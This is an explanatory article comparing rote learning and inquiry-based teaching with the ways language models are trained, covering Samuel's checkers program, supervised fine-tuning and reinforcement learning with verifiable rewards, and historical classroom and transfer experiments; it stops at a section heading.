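# Rote learning and inquiry in schools as analogies for training AI models on fixed answers

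## What does it mean to compare training a model with teaching a pupil?

Rote learning means memorising material by repetition, without linking it to what one already understands. In inquiry-based learning, students reach conclusions through their own investigation. Educators have argued over the two since the 1890s, and AI developers have borrowed the contrast to describe their own work. A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers gradually so that the program's output scores better on some measure, often agreement with an answer set in advance (a fixed target). A pupil who can recite the right answer may not be able to handle a new problem, and the same is true of a model that reproduces the right answer.

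### Samuel's checkers program and Sutskever's two students

The borrowing of terms from teaching goes back at least to Arthur Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), which described two procedures by which an IBM computer improved its play, "rote learning" and "generalization". The basic program chose a move by looking a few moves ahead and scoring the resulting positions with a formula that weighed factors such as extra pieces and freedom of movement.

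Under rote learning, the program saved positions that came up in play, along with the scores that look-ahead had given them. When a later search reached a saved position, the program used the stored score instead of the formula. If that score came from three moves of look-ahead, a three-move search that ended there effectively looked six moves ahead. The program then saved the six-move score, which could extend later searches further. It deleted positions from the memory tape if they went unused for long enough, a feature Samuel based on the frailty of human memory. The tape eventually held about 53,000 positions.

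The generalization procedure changed the formula for scoring positions instead of storing a library of them. At each turn, the program compared its earlier score for a position with the score that look-ahead produced one move later, then shifted weight among 16 terms to reduce the difference. It replaced terms that contributed little with others from a reserve list of 22.

With rote learning, the program soon imitated master play in the opening and avoided most of the obvious traps in the endgame, but its middle game stayed poor. Samuel estimated that improving it significantly would take a library at least 20 times as large. With generalization, the program played the opening weakly and the middle game well, but after 28 games it still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner. Samuel concluded that rote learning helps most when the results of an action come late or a highly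 specialised technique is needed, and that generalization helps most when there are very many possible situations. The comparison is loose, since the rote version used a formula with only four terms. Neither procedure copied a teacher. The program calculated the stored scores itself, so "rote" here meant keeping individual cases rather than a rule.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now leads SSI, drew the comparison another way in November 2025, in an interview that Dwarkesh Patel published as *Ilya Sutskever*. He was puzzled that models did so well on hard tests but, when a user asked them to fix a bug, could introduce a second bug and then bring back the first. He asked Patel to imagine two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, solves all the problems, memorises all the proof techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for perhaps 100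 hours and also does really well. Patel thought the second would have the better career, and Sutskever agreed. He said models are like the first student but more so, because developers gather every existing contest problem and generate more variations to train them on.

Sutskever offered this as an illustration, with no experiment to support it. Patel pointed to a weakness in it by asking what the second student had been doing before the 100 hours. Sutskever replied that such people have an "it" factor. When Patel suggested that a model's first stage of training might already supply the equivalent of the 10,000 hours, Sutskever doubted that this stage had any human counterpart.

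Sutskever's first student is not really a rote learner either, because solving thousands of programming problems involves working things out. The trouble, if there is any, is that the practice is narrow. Samuel's contrast was between storing cases and adjusting a rule, while Sutskever's was between narrow practice and whatever lets a person do well with little practice. Discussions of language models often focus on another contrast, between copying a supplied answer and finding one. These contrasts can fail to coincide, and the vocabulary of schooling helps to keep them separate.

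### Terms from schooling

The term "rote learning" describes how a pupil has learned something. In the glossary entry *rote learning*, Keith Taber gives the example of learning Pythagoras's theorem or Newton's third law word for word without being able to apply the idea. Recitation is a classroom routine in which pupils repeat set answers from a textbook or a teacher, and the teacher judges them on how well their answers match. Pupils can get through a recitation whether they understand the material or have only learned it by rote.

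In direct instruction, the teacher explains, demonstrates and corrects practice. The explanations may well aim at understanding, so it is a mistake to treat direct instruction as rote learning, as people sometimes do. In inquiry-based learning, the teacher may give a lot of help (guided inquiry) or very little.

Two further terms, retention and transfer, describe the results of learning. Retention is how much of what a person learned they can still recall or use after a delay. Transfer is the use of that learning on a task that differs from the one practised, either slightly (near transfer) or greatly (far transfer), though there is no sharp line between the two. For example, a pupil who has learned Ohm's law, which relates voltage, current and resistance, shows retention by writing down the formula a month after the lesson. Finding the current in a circuit laid out a little differently from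 those in the textbook is near transfer. Reasoning about water in pipes, with pressure in place of voltage, would be far transfer.

In *Rote Versus Meaningful Learning*, Richard Mayer (2002) used three imaginary pupils to show why retention and transfer need separate tests. All three read a textbook chapter on electrical circuits. The first skims it and can recall very few of the key terms, which Mayer calls no learning. The second, the rote learner, can recall the facts but cannot use them to solve a problem. The third, the meaningful learner, can do both. On a recall test, the first pupil would do badly, but the other two would get similar marks.

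### Ausubel's two distinctions

In *Educational Psychology*, the psychologist David Ausubel (1968) argued that whether pupils are told something or discover it is a separate question from whether they memorise it or understand it, so the two should not be placed on a single scale.

Ausubel distinguished how learners get content from what they do with it. In reception learning, the learner is given the whole content in its final form and has only to take it in, while in discovery learning the learner must first find the main content. Learning is meaningful when the learner relates the substance of the material, rather than its exact wording, to things they already know. The material must allow such a connection, and the learner must set out to make one. Novak and Cañas, who restate Ausubel's account, add that the language and examples must be ones the learner can relate to prior knowledge.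 When these conditions aren't met, the learning is rote, whether the content was given or discovered.

All four combinations turn up in schools:

- **Told, and learned by rote.** A pupil memorises that W is the symbol for tungsten. Ausubel counted chemical symbols among the few things in a curriculum that come close to pure rote learning, since the choice of symbol is arbitrary.
- **Told, and learned meaningfully.** An older pupil reads a definition of "democracy" and connects it with what he or she knows about elections and governments.
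- **Discovered, but by rote.** A class follows a laboratory procedure like a cookbook recipe and obtains the expected result with no grasp of the principle. Ausubel's other example is the student who gets the right answers in algebra by memorising types of problem and mechanical ways of moving the symbols about.
- **Discovered, and learned meaningfully.** Pupils measure the current in a wire at several voltages, work out how the two vary together, and relate the pattern to what they know of circuits.

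Ausubel took a side in the school dispute and thought discovery was an inefficient way to convey the content of a subject. He also concedes in his preface that there were few experiments on meaningful verbal learning. But the two questions are separate whether or not he was right about efficiency, because mixed cases exist, such as following a recipe in a chemistry lesson.

### Three ways of training a language model

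A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. It writes by picking a token, adding it to the text and repeating.

In a post on X, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy compared the main kinds of training to the parts of a textbook. Pretraining corresponds to the exposition, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) corresponds to the worked problems, which come with full solutions. Reinforcement learning corresponds to the practice problems at the end of the chapter, which usually have a final answer at the back of the book but no worked solution.

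Pretraining is the first and largest stage. The model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Nathan Lambert, 2026) lists recent models pretrained on 25 trillion tokens or more. The resulting model continues whatever text it is given. Lambert notes that, given "What is the capital of France?", it might continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", because lists of questions are common on the web.

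SFT turns this into a program that answers. Someone supplies pairs of prompts and good responses, and training adjusts the model to reproduce the responses. The quantity that training reduces, called the loss, is

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the supplied response of $T$ tokens, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is everything in the response before it, and $\theta$ is the model's adjustable numbers. To compute the loss, we take the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token in the supplied response, based on the prompt and the tokens before it, then add up the logarithms and change the sign. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one at 0.01 adds about 4.6.

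Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same loss as pretraining, except that prompt tokens do not count. The developers of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning toolkit, explain that the aim is to learn how to answer the question, not to learn the question itself. At each position the model works from the supplied response so far, never from its own writing, so during SFT it gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes.

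Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) turns the arrangement round. The model writes complete attempts, called rollouts, and an automatic check marks them. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly documented models, introduced the name. Earlier reinforcement learning for chatbots took its marks from a second model that had learned to predict human preferences, and *Tulu 3* put a checking function in its place. *Experience Augmented Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives the objective in a standard form, which in slightly simpler notation is

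$$J_{\text{RLVR}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,a)\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{o\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[R(o,a)\big]$$

The pair $(x,a)$ is a question and its correct answer from the training set $D$, and $o$ is a rollout, one of the model's attempts at the question. $\pi_\theta$ is reinforcement learning's notation for the same model. The reward $R$ is 1 if the final answer in the rollout matches $a$, and 0 otherwise. The two $\mathbb{E}$ symbols are averages over the questions and over the attempts the model would write. Because the reward is 1 or 0, the whole expression is the share of the model's own attempts that reach the correct answer, and the goal of training is to raise it.

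One of Lambert's examples, finding the sum of all prime numbers below 20, shows the difference between SFT and RLVR. The answer is 77. Suppose the supplied solution adds the primes in order: 2 + 3 = 5, then 5 + 5 = 10, and so on. Under SFT, the model is trained to reproduce that running total token by token. A model that favoured a quicker route, pairing 11 with 19 and 13 with 17, would incur a higher loss, although the mathematics is just as good. Under RLVR, either route receives a reward of 1 if it ends in 77. So does a rollout that wrongly counts 1 as a prime but still reaches 77 by losing 1 in the addition, because $R$ does not depend on the chain of thought, the written reasoning before the answer.

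SFT therefore fixes the whole text, while RLVR usually fixes only the final result. Some developers fix a little more by adding small rewards for putting the reasoning in a set format or keeping to one language. For programming tasks, the check may be to run the code on test cases, which fixes less than a single answer would because many different programs could pass. Lambert, who worked on *Tulu 3*, recalls that the method was nearly called "RL with Ground Truth rewards", and that cases like these made "verifiable" the better word.

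| Training | Is the answer supplied? | What is scored? | How varied is the practice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | There is no separate answer; the text is its own target | Every token | Very: trillions of tokens on all kinds of subjects |
| SFT | Yes, in full | Every token of the response | As varied as the examples, but with set wording; typically 1 or 2 passes |
| RLVR | Only to the checker | Usually the final result of each rollout | Often few questions, with many passes and new attempts each time |

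The last column shows that RLVR involves far more repetition than SFT, so repetition alone is a poor sign of rote learning. Lambert puts ordinary SFT at one or two epochs (full passes through the training set), against hundreds or thousands for RLVR. The *Tulu 3* recipe used about a million examples for SFT and about 10,000 prompts for RLVR. In RLVR, the model's attempt at a question changes from one pass to the next, and the method depends on that variation. If every attempt at a question succeeds, or every one fails, the marks give no basis for favoring one attempt over another, so many developers keep only questions that the starting model gets right between 20% and 80% of the time.

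In Ausubel's terms, SFT looks like reception and RLVR like discovery, but this leaves open his other question, whether the learning is rote or meaningful. A model might learn a general method from worked solutions, as a pupil can from a clear explanation, and a model rewarded for right answers might learn the equivalent of memorised problem types. Experiments are needed to show whether and how often each happens. Most current models also combine both kinds of training. The developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, for example, first fine-tuned it on more than 100,000 samples of reasoning and then used large-scale RLVR. Next, they fine-tuned it on about 800,000 samples, built largely from the output of the RLVR stage, and finished with more reinforcement learning. Some of what a model copies in SFT may therefore be correct solutions that an earlier version found through RLVR.

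### Memorisation and out-of-distribution tests

Machine learning has its own counterparts to retention and transfer. A model has memorised a training example if it can reproduce the example because it was in the training data. The output alone doesn't show whether this is the cause. A model that completes "7 × 8 =" with 56 may have stored that line, or it may be able to multiply small numbers and would have given the same answer without having seen it. Memorisation in this sense is narrower than rote learning in a pupil, because it concerns only what the model can reproduce and where that ability came from, not whether the model has connected the example to anything else.

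The usual first precaution is to test a model on examples kept out of training. If these come from the same source as the training examples, they may still be very similar to them. An out-of-distribution test uses cases that differ systematically from the training cases. If a model was trained to add three-digit numbers, an ordinary test would use new problems with three-digit numbers, and an out-of-distribution test could use five-digit numbers. The ordinary test is closer to near transfer, while the out-of-distribution test can approach far transfer if its cases differ enough from the training cases.

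A teacher has at least a rough idea of what a pupil's lessons covered. It is much harder to judge what a model has seen in pretraining, because a test that is new relative to the fine-tuning examples may closely resemble something in the trillions of tokens of earlier text. In the interview with Patel, Sutskever made the related complaint that it is very hard to understand how a model relies on its pretraining data, and so hard to tell whether a given mistake reflects a chance gap in that data.

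## What have the two sides of the school dispute argued since the 1890s?

In 1892 Joseph Mayer Rice, a paediatrician turned journalist, spent six months observing classes in American city schools. *The Forum*, a monthly magazine, ran his reports in nine consecutive issues, and they set off a public quarrel over recitation. Reformers on one side wanted pupils to investigate things for themselves. The other side changed a good deal over the next seventy years, and by the 1960s the leading critics of discovery learning did not want to bring recitation back.

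### A recitation lesson

New Learning Online's *Why Should They Look Behind Them?* reprints Rice's account of a geography lesson he watched in Boston. The pupils opened their books at a map of North America, put a forefinger on Cape Farewell and ran it down the eastern coast, calling out each cape as they touched it. Then they closed the books, ran a finger down the cover and named the capes from memory, north to south. The teacher also asked how many senses they were using. The answer was three with the book open (sight, hearing and touch) and two with it closed.

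The teacher could check whether a pupil gave the right names in the right order, and a pupil who did had succeeded. As Rice describes the lesson, pupils didn't need to know what a cape is.

Some teachers checked posture as well. In a New York classroom that Rice described, the children stood motionless several times a day for recitations of 20 to 25 minutes, with the tips of their shoes touching the edge of a floorboard. One teacher asked a boy how he could learn anything with his knees and toes out of order. The historian Barbara Finkelstein quotes this scene in *The Moral Dimensions of Pedagogy*, alongside many recollections of nineteenth-century primary schools. She found only three accounts of teachers drawing out pupils' own ideas, and no accounts of a discussion in which pupils had to interpret or criticise a textbook.

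A few teachers did explain. One in Massachusetts in the 1830s started geography by showing pupils a pin an inch long, so they had a clear idea of an inch before they read the word in the book. But Finkelstein writes that even teachers like this one judged pupils by how closely they could reproduce the lesson. She warns that her sources cannot show how common each practice was.

Rice's reports need similar caution, since he was campaigning for reform. But *Familiar Chronicles* (Smith, 1981) says he chose classes at random so that officials could not steer him to model ones. He also found things to praise. *Chanting Choristers* (Johnson, 1994), a history of unison recitation in Baltimore, lists four school systems that Rice thought had partly moved beyond "mechanical" teaching: Indianapolis, Minneapolis, St. Paul and La Porte, Indiana. *The December Forum*, a column in the Atlanta newspaper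 The Sunny South, described the volume of comment on the series as perhaps unequalled for a magazine. School administrators were furious. In 1895 the National Education Association, which they then controlled, attacked Rice, though Smith says it mostly criticized his prose style and mocked him for being "scientific".

The complaint predated Rice's. In 1845, a committee that examined Boston pupils reported that the pupils could name the rivers of four neighbouring states but could not say why those rivers ran in opposite directions.

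### Purposeful activity or specific bonds?

The philosopher John Dewey opened an experimental school at the University of Chicago in 1896. In *The School and Society* (1899), he recalled struggling to find suitable desks for it. One dealer told him that he wanted desks children could work at, but all the ones on sale were made for listening. Dewey thought children should meet a subject through an activity that raised a real difficulty. For example, his pupils handled raw cotton and wool, and one group spent thirty minutes picking cotton fibres from the seeds by hand and got less than an ounce. They could then work out why the cotton industry had developed later than the woollen one.

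Dewey described the steps of such thinking in *How We Think* (1910). A person feels a difficulty, defines it, thinks of a possible solution, works out what would follow if it were right, and then observes or experiments to test it. The Boston lesson on capes had none of these steps because it began with the answers.

William Kilpatrick, Dewey's follower at Teachers College in New York, went further in *The Project Method* (1918). He wanted schooling built from projects that pupils wholeheartedly intended to carry out, such as making a dress or putting on a play. The pupil would form the purpose, make the plan, carry it out and judge the result. Kilpatrick was later asked whether a teacher should simply give a boy growing corn a good plan. He replied that this was right if the aim was to grow corn, but that the boy should make his own plan if the aim was for him to learn to plan. Dewey was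 less willing to leave decisions to the child. In *Experience and Education* (1938) he criticized progressive schools that treated any adult direction as an intrusion, and he insisted that some experiences teach nothing or do harm.

Edward Thorndike, a psychologist who also taught at Teachers College, had a different idea of learning. He thought that learning something meant forming a bond between a situation and a response, and that practice and satisfying results strengthened the bond. In this view, the teacher's job is to decide which bonds are worth having and to arrange enough practice on each. In *The Psychology of Arithmetic* (1922), Thorndike broke column addition into separate abilities, including keeping one's place in the column, remembering each running total, and adding a number on the page to a number held in mind. A pupil who knows that 6 + 7 = 13 may still need practice on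 26 + 7.

This is a theory of drill, but Thorndike did not defend the old recitation. In the same book he criticized wasteful and harmful bonds, and wanted schools to drop sums that nobody meets outside a classroom. He held that reasoning itself consists of many habits working together, so a pupil who lacks the habits has nothing to reason with. Kilpatrick used Thorndike's laws of learning to defend projects, arguing that a pupil who wants the result will find success more satisfying and so form stronger bonds.

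William Brownell, an educational psychologist, rejected both programmes in a 1935 essay on the learning and teaching of arithmetic. He objected that drill teaches arithmetic as unrelated facts and tests only the answer. Two children may answer "12" to 7 + 5, one by counting on from seven and the other by seeing that 7 + 3 makes 10, with 2 left over. More drill may just make the first child count faster. He also objected to leaving arithmetic to come up in projects, because it comes up too rarely and in no useful order. Brownell wanted teachers to present arithmetic as a connected system in which pupils understand, for instance, why "carrying" works in terms of tens and units. He wanted to judge learning by whether a pupil could deal sensibly with quantities, and he treated speed at figuring as only a part of that.

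Brownell supported practice but argued that it should come after the pupil has grasped an idea, to make it quick and reliable. *Arithmetic Drills and Review on a Computer-Based Teletype* (1966), a paper on an early computer system for drilling pupils, cites him on the need for well-planned drill. His position doesn't fit either camp, and it is quite close to what many later defenders of direct instruction said.

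### Bruner's case for discovery and Ausubel's reply

The argument revived around 1960, when American scientists were rewriting school courses. Jerome Bruner, a Harvard psychologist, wrote up a ten-day meeting of 35 scholars as *The Process of Education*. Time's *Education* summarised the book as saying that pupils should learn a subject's most basic ideas early, which would free them to explore harder things with growing excitement.

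In one of Bruner's examples, a class received a map of the north-central United States that showed rivers, lakes and natural resources but no place names, and the pupils had to work out where the main cities would be. Some put a great city where the lakes met, because of water transport. Others put one near the iron ore or on the best farmland. A pupil who put Chicago in the wrong place could still have learned something about why cities grow where they do.

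In *The Act of Discovery* (1961), Bruner claimed four benefits for this kind of work. Pupils get better at organising evidence to solve problems. They come to work for the satisfaction of finding out and need marks or praise less. They learn how to conduct an inquiry, and in a passage reprinted by The Marginalian (2015), Bruner wrote that he had never seen anyone improve at inquiry except by doing it. Finally, they remember the material better because they have arranged it in their own way and know where to look for it. Bruner also granted that discovery favours a well-prepared mind, which leaves open how the mind becomes prepared.

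Ausubel based his reply on his distinction between how pupils meet an idea and what they do with it. He accepted that young children need concrete experience before an abstract statement can mean much to them. But he argued that older pupils can understand a principle when it is explained to them, and that making them rediscover it takes time they could spend learning more. Other people discovered most of what any educated person knows. Skill at solving problems in a subject depends largely on knowing the subject, so a course that covers little content for the sake of inquiry may not even produce good inquirers.

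Bruner and Ausubel were partly arguing about different goals. A clear explanation might take ten minutes and teach pupils why cities grow near water as well as the map exercise does. It is harder to see how an explanation could replace practice if the goal is for pupils to get good at forming and testing guesses. On that point, though, Bruner was reporting his own experience, and he offered no comparison of pupils taught in different ways.

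### The case for knowing things by heart

Defenders of memorisation argue that thinking is slow and limited, so it should not be used for what memory can supply. The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead made this point in a passage about good notation in *An Introduction to Mathematics* (1911). He wrote that civilisation advances as people become able to do a growing number of important things without thinking about them. He compared acts of thought to cavalry charges, which an army can make only a few times and should save for decisive moments.

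To work out 38 × 7, a pupil who knows the tables recalls that 8 × 7 is 56, writes 6, carries 5, recalls that 3 × 7 is 21, adds the 5 and gets 266. A pupil who doesn't know 8 × 7 has to add eights, which takes six additions, and may well lose track of the larger calculation. If the multiplication is one step in a problem about the cost of a school trip, the second pupil has less attention left to consider whether multiplying was the right step.

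The case for teaching facts also rests on the point that nobody can reason with facts they do not have. Daniel Willingham, a cognitive psychologist, argues in *Why Don't Students Like School?* (2009) that critical thinking draws constantly on what is already in long-term memory. The Boston pupils of 1845 could not explain why the rivers ran in different directions, but any pupil who could would have needed to know where the rivers and mountains were. Looking facts up is only a partial substitute, because pupils have to know enough to see which facts matter.

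This is a strong argument for having knowledge in memory, but a weaker one for rote learning, since pupils can also come to remember something by understanding it and then using it often. The physicist Richard Feynman's *The Problem of Teaching Physics in Latin America* (1963) is a fierce attack on memorisation, yet in it he said that he was not against memorising as such and that it was good, if not essential, to know 7 × 8 by heart. He objected to teaching that used nothing else.

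### Feynman's students in Brazil

Critics of rote learning argue that a pupil can pass by matching words to words without knowing what they refer to. Feynman's best-known example comes from a course on electricity and magnetism that he taught to future teachers in Rio de Janeiro in the early 1950s. In his memoir *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman* (1997, first published in 1985), he describes handing out strips of polaroid, which passes only light whose electric field points in a certain direction. He asked the students how to find that direction with a single strip, and nobody knew. They still didn't answer when he suggested looking at the light reflected from the bay outside.

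Then Feynman asked about Brewster's angle, and the students answered at once. It is the angle at which light reflecting off a material becomes completely polarised, and its tangent equals the material's refractive index. (For water the index is about 1.33, which gives an angle of about 53 degrees from the vertical.) The students also knew immediately which way the reflected light is polarised, which Feynman admits he had to think about. But they had not connected "a medium with an index" with water. They saw the reflection brighten and dim only after he told them to look at the bay through the strip and turn it.

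Feynman compared the students to a computer that responds to the right keywords. They had an answer stored under "Brewster's angle" but nothing under "look at the water". In the 1963 speech he made the same point with a book's index, and asked why anyone would hire such a student when a book gives equally good answers and needs no food.

Silence in a classroom can have other causes. Feynman reports that students ridiculed classmates who asked questions, accusing them of wasting time. An incident from an oral entrance examination may therefore be better evidence. A candidate correctly said that light passing at an angle through a sheet of material comes out parallel to its original path but shifted sideways, and he calculated the size of the shift. Afterwards Feynman asked him what would happen to the image of something on the table if he looked at it through a glass book and tilted the book.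 The candidate said the image would turn by twice the angle of the tilt, which is the rule for a mirror. He could calculate as well as recite when the examiners posed the problem in their wording, but he did not recognize the same problem when it was about a glass book.

This is one visitor's account, polished by retelling, and it isn't evidence of how many Brazilian students were like that. In a talk at the end of the year, Feynman conceded that two of his students had done well and that he knew a good physicist educated entirely in Brazil. Both students then stood up and said that they had come from abroad, and the physicist explained that he had taught himself by reading during the war, when the professors were away. His case bears on the dispute because reading is also a way of being told things. The other students had failed to learn because they never connected the words they were told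 to anything.

Feynman's remedy supports the same conclusion. The first-year textbook defined triboluminescence as the light that crystals emit when crushed. He proposed that it instead tell readers to crush a lump of sugar with pliers in the dark and look for a bluish flash. Readers would still learn of the flash from a book, but they would know what the word meant and could try it at home.

### How the opponents changed

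Rice and Dewey attacked lessons in which the teacher set a text and then checked the wording. Their successors in the inquiry movement have mostly faced opponents who favour clear explanation and guided practice. From the 1960s Siegfried Engelmann, who designed teaching programmes for young children, argued that pupils fail because teachers explain badly. He wrote lessons in which the teacher shows carefully chosen examples and counterexamples of an idea, corrects mistakes immediately, and then tests pupils on examples they have not seen. In the 1980s Barak Rosenshine, an educational researcher, argued for presenting new material in small steps, checking that pupils understand it and guiding their first attempts. Critics of inquiry made much the same argument in the exchange that began in 2006.

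The two kinds of lesson can look alike. Engelmann's pupils often answered in unison, as children in Baltimore did in Rice's day, but the teacher was listening for something different. When a class chants the capes in order, the teacher learns only that the pupils can recite them. When pupils who have seen several slopes have to say whether a new one is steeper, they can use the chant they were taught only if they have grasped the idea.

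So a trial in which explanation with corrected practice beat independent investigation would not vindicate the Boston geography lesson, because neither group of pupils was taught that way. Likewise, the failures of Feynman's students and Rice's pupils are reasons to distrust recitation, but those pupils had hardly any explanation either, so their failures are no reason to think that pupils should have to find things out for themselves.

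## What does rote learning do for memory and for new problems in people?

Defenders of recitation argued that it trained the mind whether or not the material was worth knowing. Many nineteenth-century educators believed that the mind had general powers, such as memory, attention and reasoning, and that hard practice on any material strengthened the whole power. According to this doctrine, known as formal discipline, a pupil who memorised Latin verbs would get better at remembering everything else. Psychologists could test this claim about far transfer.

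In these early experiments, memorising did little for memory in general. William James reported in 1890 that memorising *Paradise Lost* had not improved his memorising of French poetry. In 1911, W. G. Sleight ran a larger experiment with 84 girls whose average age was 12 years and 8 months. All of them took ten memory tests at the beginning, middle and end of a six-week period. One group had no training, and the other three spent 720 minutes learning poetry, learning numerical tables, or writing out the gist of prose passages. Repeating the tests raised scores by 52 points on average, and the training added only 9, 5 and 10 points respectively. In a second experiment, women students who practised on the gist of prose did better at prose but worse at nonsense syllables than students with no training.

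### Thorndike and identical elements

Edward Thorndike, whose theory of bonds supported drill in arithmetic, did more than anyone to discredit formal discipline. In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (1901), he and fellow psychologist Robert Woodworth trained six people to judge areas by eye. Each person did one to two thousand trials, guessing the area of a paper rectangle of between 10 and 100 square centimetres and then looking up the true figure. Before and after training, they judged other pieces of paper without learning the true areas. These included 13 rectangles and 27 other shapes of similar size (triangles, circles and irregular shapes).

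All six people improved at the task they practised. On the triangles, circles and irregular shapes, one person's average error fell by 81%, three people's fell by 17% to 30%, and two people got worse, one of them by 75%. The person who improved most had learned to correct for a constant error in one direction, which works for triangles as well as rectangles.

In the third paper of the series, Thorndike and Woodworth had five people practise marking every printed word that contained both *e* and *s*. Their gains in speed partly carried over to other letter pairs, but their gains in accuracy mostly did not. Accuracy rose most for words with *s* and *p* and words with *e* and *r*, which share a letter with the practised pair, and only when the page looked like the practice pages.

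Results like these led to the theory of identical elements, which holds that practice on one task improves another only to the extent that the two share parts. In Thorndike's example, addition helps with multiplication because multiplying includes adding. The theory implies that a pupil who recites the names of capes gets better at tasks that require those names.

The experiments were small, and the area experiment had no untrained group for comparison. In the word experiment, eight untrained people still worked 5% to 14% faster the second time, so part of the apparent carry-over came from repeating the test. Only four people did the further runs in the third paper. Thorndike and Woodworth called the experiments "rough" and claimed to show only general tendencies.

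The theory is also hard to disprove, because Thorndike counted ideas of method and general principles among the elements that two tasks can share. By that definition, a pupil who applies a law of physics to a new case has transferred an identical element.

### Judd's darts and an air gun

Charles Judd, another psychologist, thought that generalisations were what mattered. In *The Relation of Special Training to General Intelligence* (1908), he described an experiment in which boys of about 11 threw small darts at a target under water. Light bends as it passes from water into air, which is called refraction, so the target is not where it appears to be. One group heard a full explanation of refraction and the other heard none. With the target 12 inches down, the two groups did about equally well, because all the boys had to learn to control a dart. When Judd reduced the depth to 4 inches, the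 boys who had heard the explanation adjusted quickly, while the others kept making large errors.

The National Research Council's *Learning and Transfer* (2000), a chapter in a survey of research on learning, calls this one of the most famous early studies of learning with understanding. Yet Judd's account is about a paragraph long and omits the number of boys, their scores and the wording of the explanation. The only check that the groups were equal was teachers' opinions of how bright the boys were.

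Gordon Hendrickson and William Schroeder tried to repeat the experiment in *Transfer of Training in Learning to Hit a Submerged Target* (1941). Their darts bounced off the water, which also took a long time to settle after each throw, so they switched to an air gun. They tested 90 eighth-grade boys in three groups of 30. One group got no explanation. Group A read a short account of refraction with a diagram. Group B read the same account plus a sentence saying that the deeper the water, the farther the real object lies from its image. Each boy shot at a target 6 inches underwater until he hit it three times in a row, then did the same at 2 inches.

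A memorised correction would fail when the depth changed. For a boy of average height, the target appeared 3.11 inches from its true position at the first depth and 1.04 inches from it at the second. A shot counted as a hit if it landed within 0.69 inches of the centre. A boy who had learned only to aim about three inches from the image would therefore miss by about two inches at the second depth.

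| Group | Trials needed at 6 inches | Trials needed at 2 inches | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 9.10 | 6.03 | 3.07 |
| Group A: refraction | 8.50 | 5.37 | 3.13 |
| Group B: refraction and the effect of depth | 7.73 | 4.63 | 3.10 |

Hendrickson and Schroeder concluded that they had confirmed Judd's finding, because the boys given the fullest explanation did best at the new depth. But these boys also did best at the first depth, where Judd had seen no difference, and all three groups needed about three fewer trials the second time. The explanation seems to have helped a little at both depths, but there is no clear sign that it increased how much the boys carried over from the first to the second. Only the difference between the first group and group B at 2 inches was large enough to be hard to attribute to chance.

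The boys who were given no explanation adapted to the new depth, unlike Judd's, so they had learned something more useful than a fixed correction. Many boys in every group made remarks such as "I see the catch". So the two experiments together give only modest support to the idea that explaining a principle helps people when conditions change, and a boy could also work out where to aim by shooting and missing.

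### A parallelogram and a subtraction

The best-known example of people learning a rule without understanding why it works comes from Max Wertheimer, a founder of Gestalt psychology, which studied how people grasp a structure as a whole. His book *Productive Thinking* (1945) describes pupils learning to find the area of a parallelogram.

A parallelogram with a base of 10 cm, slanting sides of 5 cm and a height of 4 cm has an area of 40 square centimetres. A pupil taught by rote finds this by dropping a perpendicular from an upper corner to the base, measuring it, and multiplying 10 by 4. A pupil who understands the rule can explain why it works. The perpendicular cuts off a right-angled triangle at one end, with sides of 3, 4 and 5 cm. Moved to the other end, the triangle fits against the opposite slanting side and turns the figure into a 10 by 4 cm rectangle with the same area.

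Both pupils get full marks until someone turns the parallelogram to stand on a 5 cm side. The perpendiculars from both upper corners now miss the base, so the drawing no longer looks like the one in the lesson. The second pupil can turn the page round, see that the area must still be 40, and check that the new base of 5 and height of 8 give the same answer. The pupil who knows only the procedure may be stuck. According to the National Research Council, pupils taught by rote responded to unfamiliar figures by saying, "We haven't had that yet." Pupils who had seen the rearrangement could also work with figures that weren't parallelograms, such as one with a bump on one side that fills a dent of the same shape on the other. They could also tell when no such rearrangement was possible.

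Wertheimer's evidence came mostly from classroom visits and conversations with individual children. He did not assign pupils to methods at random or count how many succeeded under each, so the example shows how a memorised rule can fail but not how often it does.

In *Meaningful vs. Mechanical Learning* (1949), William Brownell and Harold Moser collected data on a similar question from about 1,400 third-grade pupils learning to subtract with borrowing. They compared two procedures, each taught with or without reasons. To find 62 − 27 by decomposition, a pupil breaks one of the six tens into ones, takes 7 from 12 to get 5, and takes 2 tens from the remaining 5 to get 3, giving 35. To use equal additions, the pupil adds ten ones to 62 and one ten to 27, then takes 7 from 12 and 3 tens from 6. The answer is the same because adding ten to both numbers leaves their difference unchanged.

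Classes in the mechanical condition learned and practised the steps, while classes in the meaningful condition also learned why the steps work. Among pupils who learned the reasons, decomposition worked better than equal additions, and those pupils did best on types of subtraction that their teachers had not covered. Equal additions worked better among pupils taught mechanically, which may explain why earlier trials, such as one by P. B. Ballard in England in 1914, had favoured that method.

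This is better evidence than Wertheimer's, but how much explaining the reasons helped depended on what the teacher was explaining. A child can see a ten become ten ones with a bundle of sticks, but it is harder to show an eight-year-old why adding ten to both numbers is allowed. The benefit was also smaller in schools where pupils had learned their earlier arithmetic mechanically, perhaps because they had less knowledge to connect the reasons to. Whole classes followed one method, so differences between teachers could have affected the results more than the number of pupils suggests.

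M. C. Barlow looked for a broader effect in the 1930s by giving pupils two weeks of lessons in analysing, abstracting and generalising. The training transferred to new material. The 38 trained pupils raised their average score on questions about fables from 3.28 to 5.35, while the untrained pupils stayed at about 3.1. But when Barlow retested some pupils from each group a year later, the untrained pupils had caught up without the lessons, averaging 5.81 compared with 5.72 for the trained pupils.

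### Knowing a solution and failing to use it

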